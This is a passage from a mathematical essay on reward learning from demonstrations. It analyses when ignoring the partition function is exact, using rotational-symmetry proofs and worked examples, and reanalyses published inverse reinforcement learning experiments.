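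βx − x²/(2s²) = β²s²/2 − (x − βs²)²/(2s²)

The last term is the exponent of another normal density, which integrates to one after scaling. With a total base weight of one, this leaves

Z(θ) = exp(β²s²/2)

for every unit vector θ. The feature vectors cover the whole space and their norms vary widely. With two features and s = 1, a tenth of the trajectories have norms below 0.46 and another tenth have norms above 2.15.

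By the same algebra, a person with weights θ chooses demonstrations from a Gaussian of the same width, centred at βs²θ instead of zero. The expected features therefore point along θ, and the average-features estimate converges to the right answer.

### The corrected condition

Z is constant over all unit vectors θ, for every β, exactly when no rotation about the origin changes the feature distribution. The circle with a uniform density, the disc and the Gaussian all have this rotational symmetry.

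One direction is easy to prove. For any two unit vectors θ₁ and θ₂, some rotation carries one to the other. If that rotation leaves the feature distribution unchanged, θ₁·Φ and θ₂·Φ have the same distribution, so the averages of exp(βθ₁·Φ) and exp(βθ₂·Φ) are equal for every β.

The other direction takes two steps. Suppose that Z(θ₁) = Z(θ₂) for every β, and that no reward is larger than some number M. Then M − θ·Φ is never negative, and the average of exp(−β(M − θ·Φ)) is what mathematicians call the Laplace transform of its distribution. Different distributions have different Laplace transforms. *Complete Monotonicity of the Srivastava-Tomovski Function and Its Laplace-Wright Realization* (2026) includes this fact in the form needed here: if the transform of the difference between two distributions is zero everywhere, the difference itself is zero. So θ₁·Φ and θ₂·Φ have the same distribution,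 which also repairs the first step of Hoegerman and Losey's proof. (Gaussian features have no upper limit, but the conclusion still holds as long as Z is finite for every θ and β.)

The second step goes from single directions to the whole feature space, using the Cramér–Wold theorem. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2021), in *Application of the Cramér-Wold theorem to testing for invariance under group actions*, give the exact statement: if two probability distributions have the same projection onto every line, they are the same distribution. Now rotate all the features by some rotation Q. The reward of a rotated feature vector is

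θ·(QΦ) = (Qᵀθ)·Φ

where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. Qᵀθ is another unit vector, so by the first step this reward has the same distribution as θ·Φ. The rotated and original features therefore agree along every line, and by the theorem they have the same distribution. Since Q could be any rotation, the feature distribution has rotational symmetry.

According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), a random vector with this symmetry is a random radius multiplied by an independent, uniformly random direction. The features are therefore spread evenly over spheres centered at the origin, with any mixture of radii. Hoegerman and Losey's sphere is the case with only one radius, provided the trajectories cover it evenly.

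| Feature distribution | Equal norms? | Average of exp(βθ·Φ) | Value when β, σ and s are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly covered circle of radius σ | Yes | I₀(βσ) | 1.27 |
| Evenly covered sphere of radius σ, three features | Yes | sinh(βσ)/(βσ) | 1.18 |
| Evenly filled disc of radius σ | No | 2I₁(βσ)/(βσ) | 1.13 |
| Gaussian with variance s² for each feature | No | exp(β²s²/2) | 1.65 |

Some simple checks can rule out rotational symmetry. As *A Proof of the Herschel-Maxwell Theorem* (2017) sets out, all the entries of a rotationally symmetric random vector have the same distribution. If their mean and variance are finite, the entries also have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Passing these checks doesn't prove symmetry, though. The four trajectories (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) pass all of them, but Z still varies slightly with direction.

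Hoegerman and Losey acknowledge that their condition is hard to meet in practice. In their example, a robot arm might keep both its height and its tilt near zero, or let both rise to near one. They correctly conclude that Z can't be ignored, but they attribute this to the two feature vectors having different lengths. That can't be the reason, since vectors drawn from a Gaussian also differ in length. If the features run from zero to one, Z can't be ignored because the features are never negative, so their average can't be zero.

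Subtracting the average from every feature vector fixes this problem without changing the full model. But the centered features still have to be symmetrical. Height and tilt would need the same spread and no correlation, and trajectories would have to be as common along the diagonals as along the axes. The features in Hoegerman and Losey's simulations also seem unlikely to meet this standard, because each pair includes a length or a height, which cannot be negative. The simulations are therefore probably weak evidence about the case where ignoring Z is exact.

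### Restricting the weights

If a designer can't make the features symmetrical, restricting the prior instead, for example to positive weights, rarely helps. When the features are bounded, Z is an analytic function of θ, so its values on any small patch of the unit sphere determine its values on the rest of the sphere. If Z is constant over the positive weights, it must therefore be constant over the negative ones too.

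With two features, an even smaller set of directions is enough to show that the feature distribution is rotationally symmetric. Cholaquidis, Fraiman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Estimating axial symmetry using random projections* that this holds if θ·Φ has the same distribution in infinitely many directions in the plane. The result requires a condition on how fast the moments grow, which bounded features always satisfy.

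Their result fails with three features. Their counterexample is a centred Gaussian with variances 1 + ε, 1 and 1, where ε is positive. This distribution is not rotationally symmetric, but θ·Φ has variance 1 for every unit vector θ that puts no weight on the first feature. Ignoring Z is therefore exact if the prior rules out any weight on that feature. But a designer who was sure the feature had no weight would have left it out of the model.

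All the candidate weights must also have the same length. Even with perfect rotational symmetry, Z rises with the length of θ, just as it rises with β. DemPref, which combines demonstrations with preference questions, allows any length up to one. Under that symmetry, ignoring Z would leave its estimate of the direction correct but bias its belief about the length towards longer vectors.

### Constancy at a single β

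Rotational symmetry is necessary only if Z has to be constant at every β. At β = 0, Z is the total weight of the trajectories, whatever their features. At a single positive β, a distribution without rotational symmetry can still give a constant Z if its irregularities cancel, as they did in the example with one feature.

The same thing can happen with two features. Take two circles, with radii 1 and 2, each carrying half the trajectories. Let the density on the inner circle be proportional to 1 + cos t, which concentrates trajectories towards the east, and the density on the outer circle to 1 − 0.355cos t, which concentrates them slightly towards the west. The inner circle contributes a variation in Z proportional to I₁(β), and the outer circle one proportional to −0.355I₁(2β). At β = 1, these are 0.565 and −0.565, so they cancel and Z is the same in every direction. At β = 2, the outer circle's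 contribution is larger, and Z varies by 14 per cent either side of its mean.

Requiring the partition function to be constant at a single β is therefore slightly weaker than requiring rotational symmetry. The weaker condition has little practical value, because designers usually choose β by guesswork or trial and error, and a small change in β would make the partition function vary.

### The uniform sphere

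If the trajectories cover a sphere of radius σ evenly, the exponential model becomes a standard distribution from the statistics of directions. Let x = Φ/σ be the direction of the chosen features. Its density is

p(x | θ) = C(κ) exp(κθ·x), with κ = βσ

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, with mean direction θ and concentration κ. The previous section used it to describe the shortcut's belief about θ, but here it describes the demonstrations. The normalising constant C(κ) depends on the concentration but not on the mean direction, because rotating a sphere does not change areas on its surface (Jabbar, Jiang and Popov, 2026, *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution*).

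In three dimensions, the constant follows from a result of Archimedes. Slices of equal thickness cut equal areas from the surface of a sphere, so θ·Φ is spread evenly between −σ and σ. The average is therefore

E₀[exp(βθ·Φ)] = (1/2σ) ∫ exp(βu) du = sinh(βσ)/(βσ)

where the integral runs from −σ to σ.

For a fixed β, the average-features estimate is therefore also the maximum-likelihood direction. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) derives this standard result for circles and extends it to spheres. The shortcut and the full model give the same best estimate and the same posterior.

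They agree only while β is fixed, because Z still depends on β. To estimate β, set the derivative of the full log-likelihood with respect to β to zero. In three dimensions, this gives

‖Φ̄‖/σ = coth(βσ) − 1/(βσ)

If σ = 1 and the average of the demonstrated features has length 0.8, the solution is β ≈ 5. The right-hand side of the equation comes entirely from log Z, so the shortcut cannot estimate β.

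Even with Z, β is hard to estimate from a few demonstrations. A single demonstration has ‖Φ̄‖ = σ, so the equation gives β = ∞, because one choice is always perfectly consistent with itself. Jabbar and colleagues prove that no estimator of the concentration is correct on average, for any number of observations. They also cite earlier work that found the maximum-likelihood estimate is biased upward. A robot that fits β to a handful of demonstrations will therefore tend to overestimate how consistent the person is and be too confident about θ.

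### Finite sets of trajectories

With two or more features, a finite set of trajectories cannot have full rotational symmetry unless every feature vector is zero. A small enough rotation can always move a non-zero feature vector to a point where no trajectory had its feature vector before.

Z also can't happen to have the same value for every direction of θ at just one positive β. Let v be the longest feature vector, and let θ turn away from v by an angle t within some plane. If Z were constant for every real t, it would also be constant for imaginary t, because Z is an analytic function of t. At t = iy, cos t = cosh y, so the term for v is proportional to exp(β‖v‖ cosh y). As y increases, this term outgrows all the others, so Z can't be constant.

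The theory of word vectors establishes a constant partition function only in the limit of an infinite vocabulary. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) splits each word vector into a shared mean, a few dominant components and a remainder ṽ. It proves that the average of exp(c·ṽ) over the words approaches the same value for every unit vector c as the number of words goes to infinity.

With a finite set of trajectories, Z can still be exactly constant over a finite list of candidate weights. Suppose a rotation or reflection Q only rearranges the feature vectors, without changing their weights. Then Z(Qθ) = Z(θ), because the two sums have the same terms in a different order. For example, reversing the sign of either feature only rearranges the trajectories (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so at β = 1, Z is 6.30 at all four candidates (±0.6, ±0.8). Ignoring Z is therefore exact if a robot knows how strongly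 someone feels about each feature, but not whether they like or dislike it. It is not exact if the robot also has to work out which feature matters more, because exchanging the two features gives a different set of trajectories.

Keeping the partition function constant takes more symmetry when a robot must infer which single feature someone cares about and whether they like or dislike it. It is enough that every exchange of features and every reversal of sign leaves the set of trajectories unchanged. With ten features, these operations can be combined in 3.7 billion ways. But Fraiman and colleagues point out that three operations generate all the others, so a designer needs to check only those three: exchanging the first two features, moving every feature along by one place, and reversing the sign of the first.

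Fraiman and colleagues also give a statistical test for this kind of symmetry, which compares samples along randomly chosen lines. But the test would need a sample of the available trajectories, and anyone with a large sample can estimate Z from it directly.

Between the directions that symmetry relates, Z still varies, sometimes by very little. Consider six trajectories evenly spaced on a unit circle, with θ at an angle t from one of them. Then

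Z(θ) ≈ 6[I₀(β) + 2I₆(β) cos 6t]

The omitted terms are much smaller at moderate β. The average of (θ·Φ)^k is the same in every direction for every power k up to five, so the first term that varies with direction is the I₆ term. At small β, the variation is therefore proportional to β⁶.

At β = 1, Z varies by about 0.004 per cent either way, so ignoring it would distort the odds between two directions by at most 7 per cent, even with a thousand demonstrations. At β = 5, Z varies by 6 per cent either way, from 172.9 when θ points at a trajectory to 153.9 when it points midway between two. Ignoring Z can then distort the odds by a factor of 3.2 with ten demonstrations. At β = 25, Z is 14 times as large towards a trajectory as it is midway between two, so ignoring it can cause a serious error with just one demonstration.

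## What equal feature norms guarantee

If a person gives one demonstration, and every available trajectory has the same feature norm, the demonstration is optimal under the average-features estimate. The robot will therefore reproduce what it saw, even if it has misunderstood why the person did it. Ignoring the partition function Z can still give the wrong posterior, because equal feature norms don't make Z constant, as the walker with more routes to the east showed.

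### The guarantee for one demonstration

Suppose that ‖Φ(ξ′)‖ = σ for every trajectory ξ′, with σ greater than zero, and that the person demonstrates ξ. The average-features estimate is then θ̂ = Φ(ξ)/σ, the demonstration's own features scaled to length one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. For any trajectory ξ′, this gives

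θ̂·Φ(ξ′) ≤ ‖θ̂‖ ‖Φ(ξ′)‖ = σ

The demonstration reaches this limit, because θ̂·Φ(ξ) = Φ(ξ)·Φ(ξ)/σ = σ. Another trajectory can reach it only if its features point in the same direction as the demonstration's. Vectors with the same direction and length are identical, so the demonstration ties only with trajectories that have the same features.

Equal norms also turn the reward into a measure of distance. Expanding the squared distance between two feature vectors of length σ gives

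‖Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)‖² = 2σ² − 2Φ(ξ)·Φ(ξ′)

and therefore

R(ξ′, θ̂) = σ − ‖Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)‖²/(2σ)

A trajectory earns more reward the closer its features are to those of the demonstration, so maximising the learned reward means finding the available trajectory with the closest features.

This guarantee is less useful than it seems. In the environment where the person gave the demonstration, the robot could get the same result by replaying the recording. The guarantee also holds whether the demonstration was good or bad, so if the person slipped and took a poor trajectory, the average-features estimate makes that trajectory optimal.

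The full model doesn't guarantee that the demonstrated route is the best one under the estimated weights, because it allows for mistakes. Suppose a person with β = 1 has twelve routes to choose from. One has features (1, 0), one has (0.8, −0.6) and the other ten have (0, 1), so all twelve norms are one. The person takes the first route. The average-features estimate is (1, 0), and the demonstrated route is the best under it. The exact maximum-likelihood weights of length one are about (0.84, −0.55). Under these weights the demonstrated route has a reward of 0.84, but the route with features (0.8, −0.6) has a reward of 1.00.

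The exact estimate reflects the ten routes the person passed over. Avoiding all of them suggests a dislike of the second feature, and someone with that dislike would have done slightly better on a route nobody demonstrated. The full model treats the choice of a slightly worse route as chance. Without Z, the ten rejected routes have no effect on the estimate.

### A weaker condition that is enough

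The proof uses equal norms only to bound one inner product. The demonstration is optimal under the average-features estimate exactly when

Φ(ξ′)·Φ(ξ) ≤ ‖Φ(ξ)‖² for every available ξ′

The hyperplane through Φ(ξ), perpendicular to the vector from the origin to Φ(ξ), divides feature space in two. The condition holds if no trajectory's features lie on the side away from the origin.

A demonstration with the largest norm always meets the condition, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. A demonstration with a smaller norm than the alternatives can also meet it. If the person demonstrates (1, 0) and the only alternative is (0, 5), their inner product is 0 and the demonstration's squared norm is 1, so the demonstration is optimal.

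The weaker condition has a drawback, which is that it depends on which trajectory the person demonstrates. A designer usually has to choose the features before seeing any demonstrations, and would like the guarantee to hold for all of them. In a continuous space, that brings back equal norms. Let Φ(u) be the features of a trajectory that varies smoothly with some number u, such as the height at which a robot arm passes over a table. If the condition holds whichever trajectory the person picks, then Φ(u′)·Φ(u) is largest at u′ = u, so its derivative with respect to u′ is zero there:

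Φ(u)·Φ′(u) = 0

The left-hand side is also half the derivative of ‖Φ(u)‖². The norm therefore stays constant as u changes, so any two trajectories that can be smoothly deformed into each other have feature vectors of equal norm.

### Same behaviour, different weights

Even when the guarantee holds, the estimated weights can be far from the ones that the full model gives. Suppose the person demonstrates (1, 0) and the only alternative is (0, 1), with β = 1. The average-features estimate is (1, 0). In the full model, the probability of the demonstration is

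P = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·(1, −1)))

This is largest when θ points along (1, −1), so the exact answer is (1, −1)/√2. Both estimates rank the demonstrated trajectory first. However, the average-features estimate gives the second feature zero weight, while the full model gives it a negative weight because the person turned down the only option that had any of it.

The average-features estimate is 45 degrees from the exact one here, and the gap grows as the two trajectories' features become more alike. If their feature vectors have equal norms and are α degrees apart, the exact estimate points along their difference, which makes an angle of 90 − α/2 degrees with the demonstration's feature vector. For two trajectories 10 degrees apart, the estimates differ by 85 degrees. They agree only if the two trajectories have exactly opposite features.

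This matters when the robot must later choose between new options, such as (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), which also have norm one. Under the average-features estimate, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, so the robot takes the first. Under the exact estimate, their rewards are 0.14 and 0.99, so it takes the second. The estimates disagree even though the norms are equal in both environments. Equal norms guarantee only that a robot using the average-features estimate picks the new option closest to the old demonstration, and here that option has a lot of the feature the person seemed to avoid.

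### What goes wrong when norms differ

With unequal norms, the average-features estimate may not reproduce the demonstration. Suppose the person chooses (1, 0) over (2, 2), again with β = 1. The average-features estimate is (1, 0), which gives the demonstrated trajectory a reward of 1 and the rejected one a reward of 2, so the robot will choose the trajectory the person rejected. The exact estimate is (−1, −2)/√5, which gives the demonstrated trajectory −0.45 and the rejected one −2.68. The person would choose the demonstrated trajectory 90 per cent of the time under the exact estimate, but only 27 per cent of the time under the average-features estimate.

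The distance formula shows where the error comes from. For norms of any size,

Φ(ξ)·Φ(ξ′) = ½‖Φ(ξ)‖² + ½‖Φ(ξ′)‖² − ½‖Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the same for every ξ′, and the last rewards closeness to the demonstration. The middle term is a bonus for a large feature vector, and nothing in the person's behaviour supports it. In the example, (2, 2) loses 2.5 for its distance from (1, 0) but gains 3.5 from the size bonus.

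The cup from earlier, with features −5(s + 1) and −(π/2 − s) at angle s, has the same problem. Let θ now be any vector of length one. If the person holds the cup horizontal (s = 0), the features are (−5, −1.57) and the average-features estimate is (−0.95, −0.30). The reward for holding the cup at angle s is then 5.24 + 4.47s, which is highest when the cup is vertical. The vertical cup gets a higher reward than the horizontal one because its feature vector is more than twice as long.

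One way to remove the bonus is to build distance into the reward from the start. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each state by how close its features are to a learned vector of ideal features. They mainly want to measure distance in curved spaces, where inner products have no natural equivalent, but they also test an ordinary flat version:

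r(s) = −½‖φ(s) − θ‖² = θ·φ(s) − ½‖φ(s)‖² − ½‖θ‖²

Here θ can have any length. Summed over a trajectory, this reward is the linear reward with two extra terms. If every state has the same feature norm and every trajectory has the same number of steps, neither extra term varies between trajectories, so the model assigns the same probabilities as the linear one. The norm condition applies to individual states, not to whole trajectories.

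Rusu and colleagues keep the partition function. Leaving it out would do less damage here than in the linear model, because the term −½‖θ‖² stops the weights from growing. Maximising the remaining expression sets θ to the average features of the demonstrated states, without a separate constraint on its length. The reward then falls as a state's features move away from that average in any direction. Because the robot learns to aim for an average, it could not learn that someone wants as much of a feature as possible, and it would misunderstand a person who divides their time between two very different states.

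### Several demonstrations

In the linear model too, averaging can give the highest reward to a trajectory the person never chose, even if all the norms are equal. Suppose the person demonstrates (1, 0) once and (0, 1) once, and could also have chosen (1, 1)/√2, which lies between them. All three trajectories have norm one, and β = 1. The average of the demonstrations is (½, ½), so the average-features estimate is (1, 1)/√2. Under this estimate, each demonstration earns 0.71 and the unchosen trajectory earns 1.

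The exact answer is the opposite, (−1, −1)/√2. A person who liked both features equally would have tended to choose the trajectory in between, because its features add up to 1.41 and those of each demonstration add up to 1. Passing it over twice is evidence that the person dislikes the features. With β = 1 this evidence is weak, and the full model makes (−1, −1)/√2 only 1.5 times as likely as (1, 1)/√2. Without Z, the model wrongly favors (1, 1)/√2 by a factor of 17.

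With equal norms, the best trajectory under the average-features estimate is the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the demonstrations. This trajectory is a sensible compromise if the demonstrations are close together. But if someone passes a tree on the left one day and on the right the next, the trajectory closest to both may go through the tree.

A weaker guarantee still holds under θ̂, which is that the demonstrations' average reward is within σ − ‖Φ̄‖ of the best available reward. This is because their average reward is θ̂·Φ̄ = ‖Φ̄‖, and no trajectory can earn more than σ. With one demonstration, ‖Φ̄‖ = σ and the gap is zero. In the example above, ‖Φ̄‖ is 0.71, so the gap is at most 0.29, and it reaches that maximum because (1, 1)/√2 is available. If the demonstrations' feature vectors nearly cancel, ‖Φ̄‖ is close to zero and the bound is almost uninformative.

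More data doesn't restore the original guarantee. People with a finite β vary their choices, so the average of their features lies inside the sphere of radius σ, and the gap converges to a positive value instead of zero.

### Why equal norms are rare

A designer might hope to obtain equal norms by scaling the features of each state to length one. This does not work, because the trajectory features are a sum. For a trajectory of T states, each with features of length one,

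‖Φ(ξ)‖² = T + 2 Σ φ(sᵢ)·φ(sⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The norm of a trajectory's feature vector depends on how similar its states are. Two steps with features (1, 0) and (1, 0) give a sum of length 2. Steps with (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1.41, and steps with (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel to give 0. Trajectories that stay among similar states have the longest feature vectors, so the average-features estimate favours monotonous trajectories. Suppose a person spends two hours in the kitchen, with features (1, 0), and one hour in the garden, with features (0, 1). The total is (2, 1), whose squared norm is 5. Three hours in the kitchen would give (3, 0), whose inner product with (2, 1) is 6, so the robot concludes that the person would have been happier staying in the kitchen.

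If the robot can stand still, all trajectories can have equal feature norms only if their features are identical, in which case the person's choice reveals nothing. A trajectory that stays in the starting state for all T steps has norm T, so every other trajectory would need norm T as well. A sum of T unit vectors has length T only if the vectors are all the same. Since every trajectory begins in the same state, they would all have the same features as the one that stands still.

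Trajectories also differ in length. Snoswell and colleagues allow for demonstrations of different lengths, as any method for learning from taxi trips or walks must. If the robot can follow the demonstrated route twice, doing so doubles the features from Φ(ξ) to 2Φ(ξ) and the reward under the average-features estimate from ‖Φ(ξ)‖ to 2‖Φ(ξ)‖. The robot will therefore prefer following the route twice to following it once, and will prefer three times to two if it can.

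The trouble is worst with counts and distances, such as the turns and miles in the taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues, because they are never negative. Their averages are never negative either, so the average-features estimate cannot give a negative weight to something drivers dislike. Even if drivers always avoid hard left turns, the weight for that feature is zero. Suppose a driver chooses a route with 3 miles and 1 turn over one with 6 miles and 4 turns. The average-features estimate is (3, 1)/√10, which gives the chosen route a reward of 3.16 and the longer one a reward of 6.96.

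Recording costs as negative numbers doesn't help, because if every feature changes sign, the estimated weights change sign too, and every reward stays the same. Subtracting a typical feature vector from every feature vector does help, as described in the next section.

Such features arise naturally in the museum data used by Rusu and colleagues. Cameras recorded visitors walking around a ceramics gallery, and the model describes each position by its normalised distance from each of 13 exhibits and its two coordinates in the room. A visitor standing in front of a vase is at a distance of nearly zero from it, so the average-features estimate would give that distance a small positive weight. It would give larger weights to the distances from exhibits the visitor stayed away from. These weights correctly imply that the visitor likes some exhibits less than others, but they also imply that nobody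 wants to be near any of them.

### Rescaling and padding

Since equal norms rarely occur naturally, a designer might impose them by dividing each trajectory's features by their own length:

Φ̃(ξ) = Φ(ξ)/‖Φ(ξ)‖

The guarantee for one demonstration then holds for the rescaled features. But rescaling changes what the person's reward can be. A route with 1 mile and 1 turn has the same rescaled features as one with 10 miles and 10 turns, so the model assumes that people care only about the proportions of the features, not the amounts. Any trajectory whose features sum to zero cannot be rescaled.

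The larger drawback of rescaling is that the reward no longer adds up over states, because each step's contribution depends on the norm of the route's total feature vector, and so on every other step. Suppose θ = (1, 0), and a route can open with features (1, 1) or (3, 4). If the route ends there, the rescaled rewards are 0.71 and 0.60, so the first opening is better. If both routes continue with features (0, 4), the totals are (1, 5) and (3, 8), the rescaled rewards are 0.20 and 0.35, and the second opening is better. Standard planning algorithms build the best route out of the best partial routes, which works only if the value of an opening does not depend on what follows. The recursion that computes Z in small problems relies on the same property, so rescaling also rules out the exact method of handling the partition function that takes the least computation.

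Dividing by the number of steps instead would remove most of the effect of trajectory length, but it would not make the norms equal. If each state's feature vector has norm one, the average of these vectors over a trajectory can have any norm from zero to one.

Padding tries to equalise the norms without losing the original features. Let M be at least as large as the longest feature vector, and give every trajectory one extra feature:

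e(ξ) = √(M² − ‖Φ(ξ)‖²)

The padded vector (Φ(ξ), e(ξ)) has length M for every trajectory. In the earlier example, where the person chose (1, 0) over (2, 2), setting M = √8 gives the padded vectors (1, 0, 2.65) and (2, 2, 0). The average-features estimate is now (0.35, 0, 0.94), which gives the demonstration a reward of 2.83 and the alternative a reward of 0.71. The robot therefore repeats the person's choice, as guaranteed.

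The padding works only because the extra feature has a large weight. That feature measures how small the other features are, which means nothing to the person, and like the rescaled features, it can't be added up state by state. If the designer instead fixes its weight at zero, to keep the reward the person is supposed to have, the rewards and Z are exactly what they were before the padding, and the robot goes back to preferring (2, 2).

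Padding also does not make the partition function constant. The extra feature is never negative, so the padded vectors lie on one half of a sphere. In the example with β = 1, Z is 15.1 when θ puts all its weight on the extra feature and that weight is positive, and 1.07 when it is negative. The designer could remove this imbalance by adding a mirror image of every trajectory, with −e(ξ) in place of e(ξ). But if every rotation left the padded distribution unchanged, then so would every rotation around the extra axis, and those are the rotations of the original features. Padding therefore cannot create a rotational symmetry that the original features lacked.

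### The AverageFeatures experiments

One published experiment tests something close to the average-features estimate. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that people have usually been acting in the world for some time before a robot arrives, and so have left traces of their preferences in it. Their method, Deep RLSP, tries to infer a reward from one or a few states, without seeing the behaviour that led there.

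Lindner and Shah (2021) describe the method in a blog post also titled *Learning what to do by simulating the past*. The method first learns a feature function for states, and models that predict which action and which earlier state probably preceded a given state. It uses these models to simulate backwards from the observed state s₀, then simulates forwards with a policy trained on the current reward. It changes the weights in the direction of the backward features minus the forward features. Subtracting the forward features serves the same purpose as subtracting the expected features in the gradient of the full maximum-entropy model.

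AverageFeatures is a much simpler method that the paper includes for comparison. It sets the weights to

θ = φ(s₀)/‖φ(s₀)‖

and trains a policy on the resulting reward. This has the form of the average-features estimate, but with the features of one state in place of the sum over a trajectory. It skips both the simulation of the past and the subtraction, so a difference in performance cannot show how much either one matters by itself.

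Most of the tests use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The researchers first trained a reference policy on the true reward, then gave each method the same state from that policy. They ran each method with three random seeds and reported the average return under the true reward, with its standard error.

AverageFeatures, a simple method meant as a baseline for Deep RLSP, outperformed it on one task. Given one state from a Cheetah robot that was running backwards, AverageFeatures reached an average return of 12,443, which is 93 per cent of the reference policy's 13,361. Deep RLSP reached 5,730.

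The learned features may explain this. They come from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. Part of its training objective pulls these numbers towards a standard normal distribution, which is centred at zero and rotationally symmetric. If the features had that distribution, the partition function for a choice among single states would be constant. The norms would also be nearly equal, because a standard normal vector with 30 entries, as in the paper, has a length of about 5.4, give or take 0.7.

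The researchers did not test this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt it. They used a weight of only 0.001 for the term that pulls towards a normal distribution, so the features may have ended up far from symmetrical. They also trained the autoencoder on states that a random policy visited, which may not resemble the states of a Cheetah running at full speed. Symmetry among single states does not carry over to whole trajectories, whose states depend on one another. Neither the paper nor the post discusses the partition function or the spread of feature norms across trajectories.

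The task offers a simpler explanation. As Lindner and Shah point out, a MuJoCo state includes the robot's velocities as well as its joint positions, so a single snapshot already shows which way the Cheetah is moving. If some combination of the learned features tracks backward speed, the reward from the average-features estimate keeps increasing with that speed, without limit. The bonus for large feature vectors, which was harmful in the examples above, would then push the robot to run faster, and the true reward also increases with speed.

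A task that requires staying near one state gets no such help. On Inverted Pendulum, where the robot has to keep a pole upright, the reference policy scored 1,000, AverageFeatures scored 6, and Deep RLSP averaged 303 with a standard error of 299. Three runs with returns of about 4, 4 and 901 would produce that average and standard error. Returns on this task can't be negative, so the real ones must have been similarly lopsided, and Deep RLSP probably succeeded once and failed twice. AverageFeatures clearly failed here, but the results give little evidence of how reliably Deep RLSP does better.

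AverageFeatures also failed in several gridworlds, which are small environments made of squares. In one of them, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path would break a vase. The vase is intact in the observed state, so the feature that counts broken vases is zero, and AverageFeatures gives it a weight of zero. Nothing then stops the robot from taking the shortest path. RLSP, the predecessor of Deep RLSP, accounts for what else could have happened. If Alice did not care about the vase, she would probably have broken it before the robot arrived, so the intact vase suggests that she wants it kept that way.

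Hoegerman and Losey later tested omitting Z more directly, on whole trajectories with the exponential model. The robots that ignored Z had the largest average error in all three simulated tasks, though probably none of these tasks had equal feature norms.

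## When the partition function is nearly constant

Few feature distributions have the rotational symmetry that keeps Z exactly constant. Some come close, and a designer can bring others closer by shifting each feature and equalizing the variances. How well this works depends on β and on how widely the features vary.

### Where the features have their zero

Suppose a robot has to learn how high to hold its hand, and the designer can measure height from the floor or from the table top. The full model gives the same answer either way, because adding a fixed vector c to every Φ(ξ) multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. Without Z, adding c shifts the log odds of θ₁ over θ₂ by βK(θ₁ − θ₂)·c.

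If the table is 0.75 metres high and a trajectory has 20 steps, measuring height from the floor instead of the tabletop adds 15 to the height feature of every trajectory. At β = 1, each demonstration adds an extra 30 to the log odds that the person wants the hand high (θ = 1) rather than low (θ = −1). This multiplies the odds by about ten trillion, even though the person behaves the same way.

The initial belief that Bıyık and colleagues form from demonstrations leaves out Z, so it depends on the zero in this way. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply their approach of starting from demonstrations and refining the belief with questions to a robot arm that carries a coffee cup or a sharp utensil over a cluttered table. Most of the features are distances, such as the distance from the hand to a laptop, summed over 21 points along the trajectory. The paper does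 not specify how Z is handled. With features like these, a robot that ignored Z would tend to conclude that the person wants the cup far from everything, including the apple and the fork. There is also little reason to ignore Z here, because the simulated person picks demonstrations from a bank of 30,000 trajectories, and a sum of 30,000 terms is easy to compute.

### Expanding log Z for small β

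Some choices of zero are better than others, and an expansion of log Z shows which. Let m be the mean of the feature distribution and S its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. As before, N is the total base weight of the trajectories and E₀ the average over them. For small β, the exponential series gives

E₀[exp(βθ·Φ)] ≈ 1 + βθ·m + (β²/2) E₀[(θ·Φ)²]

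Taking the logarithm, with log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2, subtracts (β²/2)(θ·m)² and so turns the mean square into a variance:

log Z(θ) ≈ log N + βθ·m + (β²/2) θᵀSθ

Here θ·m is the average reward of the available trajectories under θ, and θᵀSθ is the variance of their rewards. The next term is β³/6 times the third central moment of the rewards, which measures how lopsided their distribution is.

Centring the feature vectors, by subtracting m from each, removes the first-order term. The second-order term is the same for every unit vector θ only if the features have equal variance in all directions, meaning S is a multiple of the identity matrix. *All-but-the-Top* derives the same two conditions for word vectors by expanding Z instead of log Z.

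Reducing β shrinks both error terms, but it also shrinks the evidence in the demonstrations. A person with weights θ* produces average features of about m + βSθ*, while a person who chooses at random produces m. Only the difference, βSθ*, provides information about θ*, and it contributes β²(θ₁ − θ₂)·Sθ* to the log odds for each demonstration. The first-order error is β(θ₁ − θ₂)·m, which usually exceeds the evidence when β is small. The second-order error is proportional to β², like the evidence, so only the third-order and later terms become negligible relative to the evidence as β shrinks.

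Suppose the features are Gaussian and uncorrelated, with mean m = (10, 5) and variances 4 and 1, and β = 0.5. One person has weights (0.6, 0.8) and another has the opposite weights, (−0.6, −0.8). In the long run, the features of their demonstrations average (11.2, 5.4) and (8.8, 4.6). The average-features estimates lie 26 and 28 degrees from the first axis. Because both estimates mostly reflect m, the shortcut gives almost the same reward for two people who want opposite things.

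After centring, the averages are (1.2, 0.4) and (−1.2, −0.4), and the two estimates are opposite, as they should be. Each is still 35 degrees from the truth. The first feature varies more among the available trajectories, so a given preference moves its average further. (For the first person, the uncentred estimate was only 27 degrees out, but that was luck, because m happens to point in roughly the right direction.)

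Hoeffding's lemma bounds the remaining error. If w is the gap between the best and worst rewards available under θ, then for centred features log(Z(θ)/N) lies between 0 and β²w²/8. If βw is at most 1 for every θ, ignoring Z after centring therefore distorts the log odds by at most 0.125 per demonstration. But at βw = 1, the demonstrator is only about 2.7 times as likely to choose the best trajectory as the worst.

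Whether β is small in this sense depends on the scale of the features. In preliminary simulations, Hoegerman and Losey found that people with β below 5 chose almost at random, and that people with β above 25 always chose the best trajectory. With features on a larger scale, a person with β = 5 might almost always choose the best trajectory.

### A correction that keeps both terms

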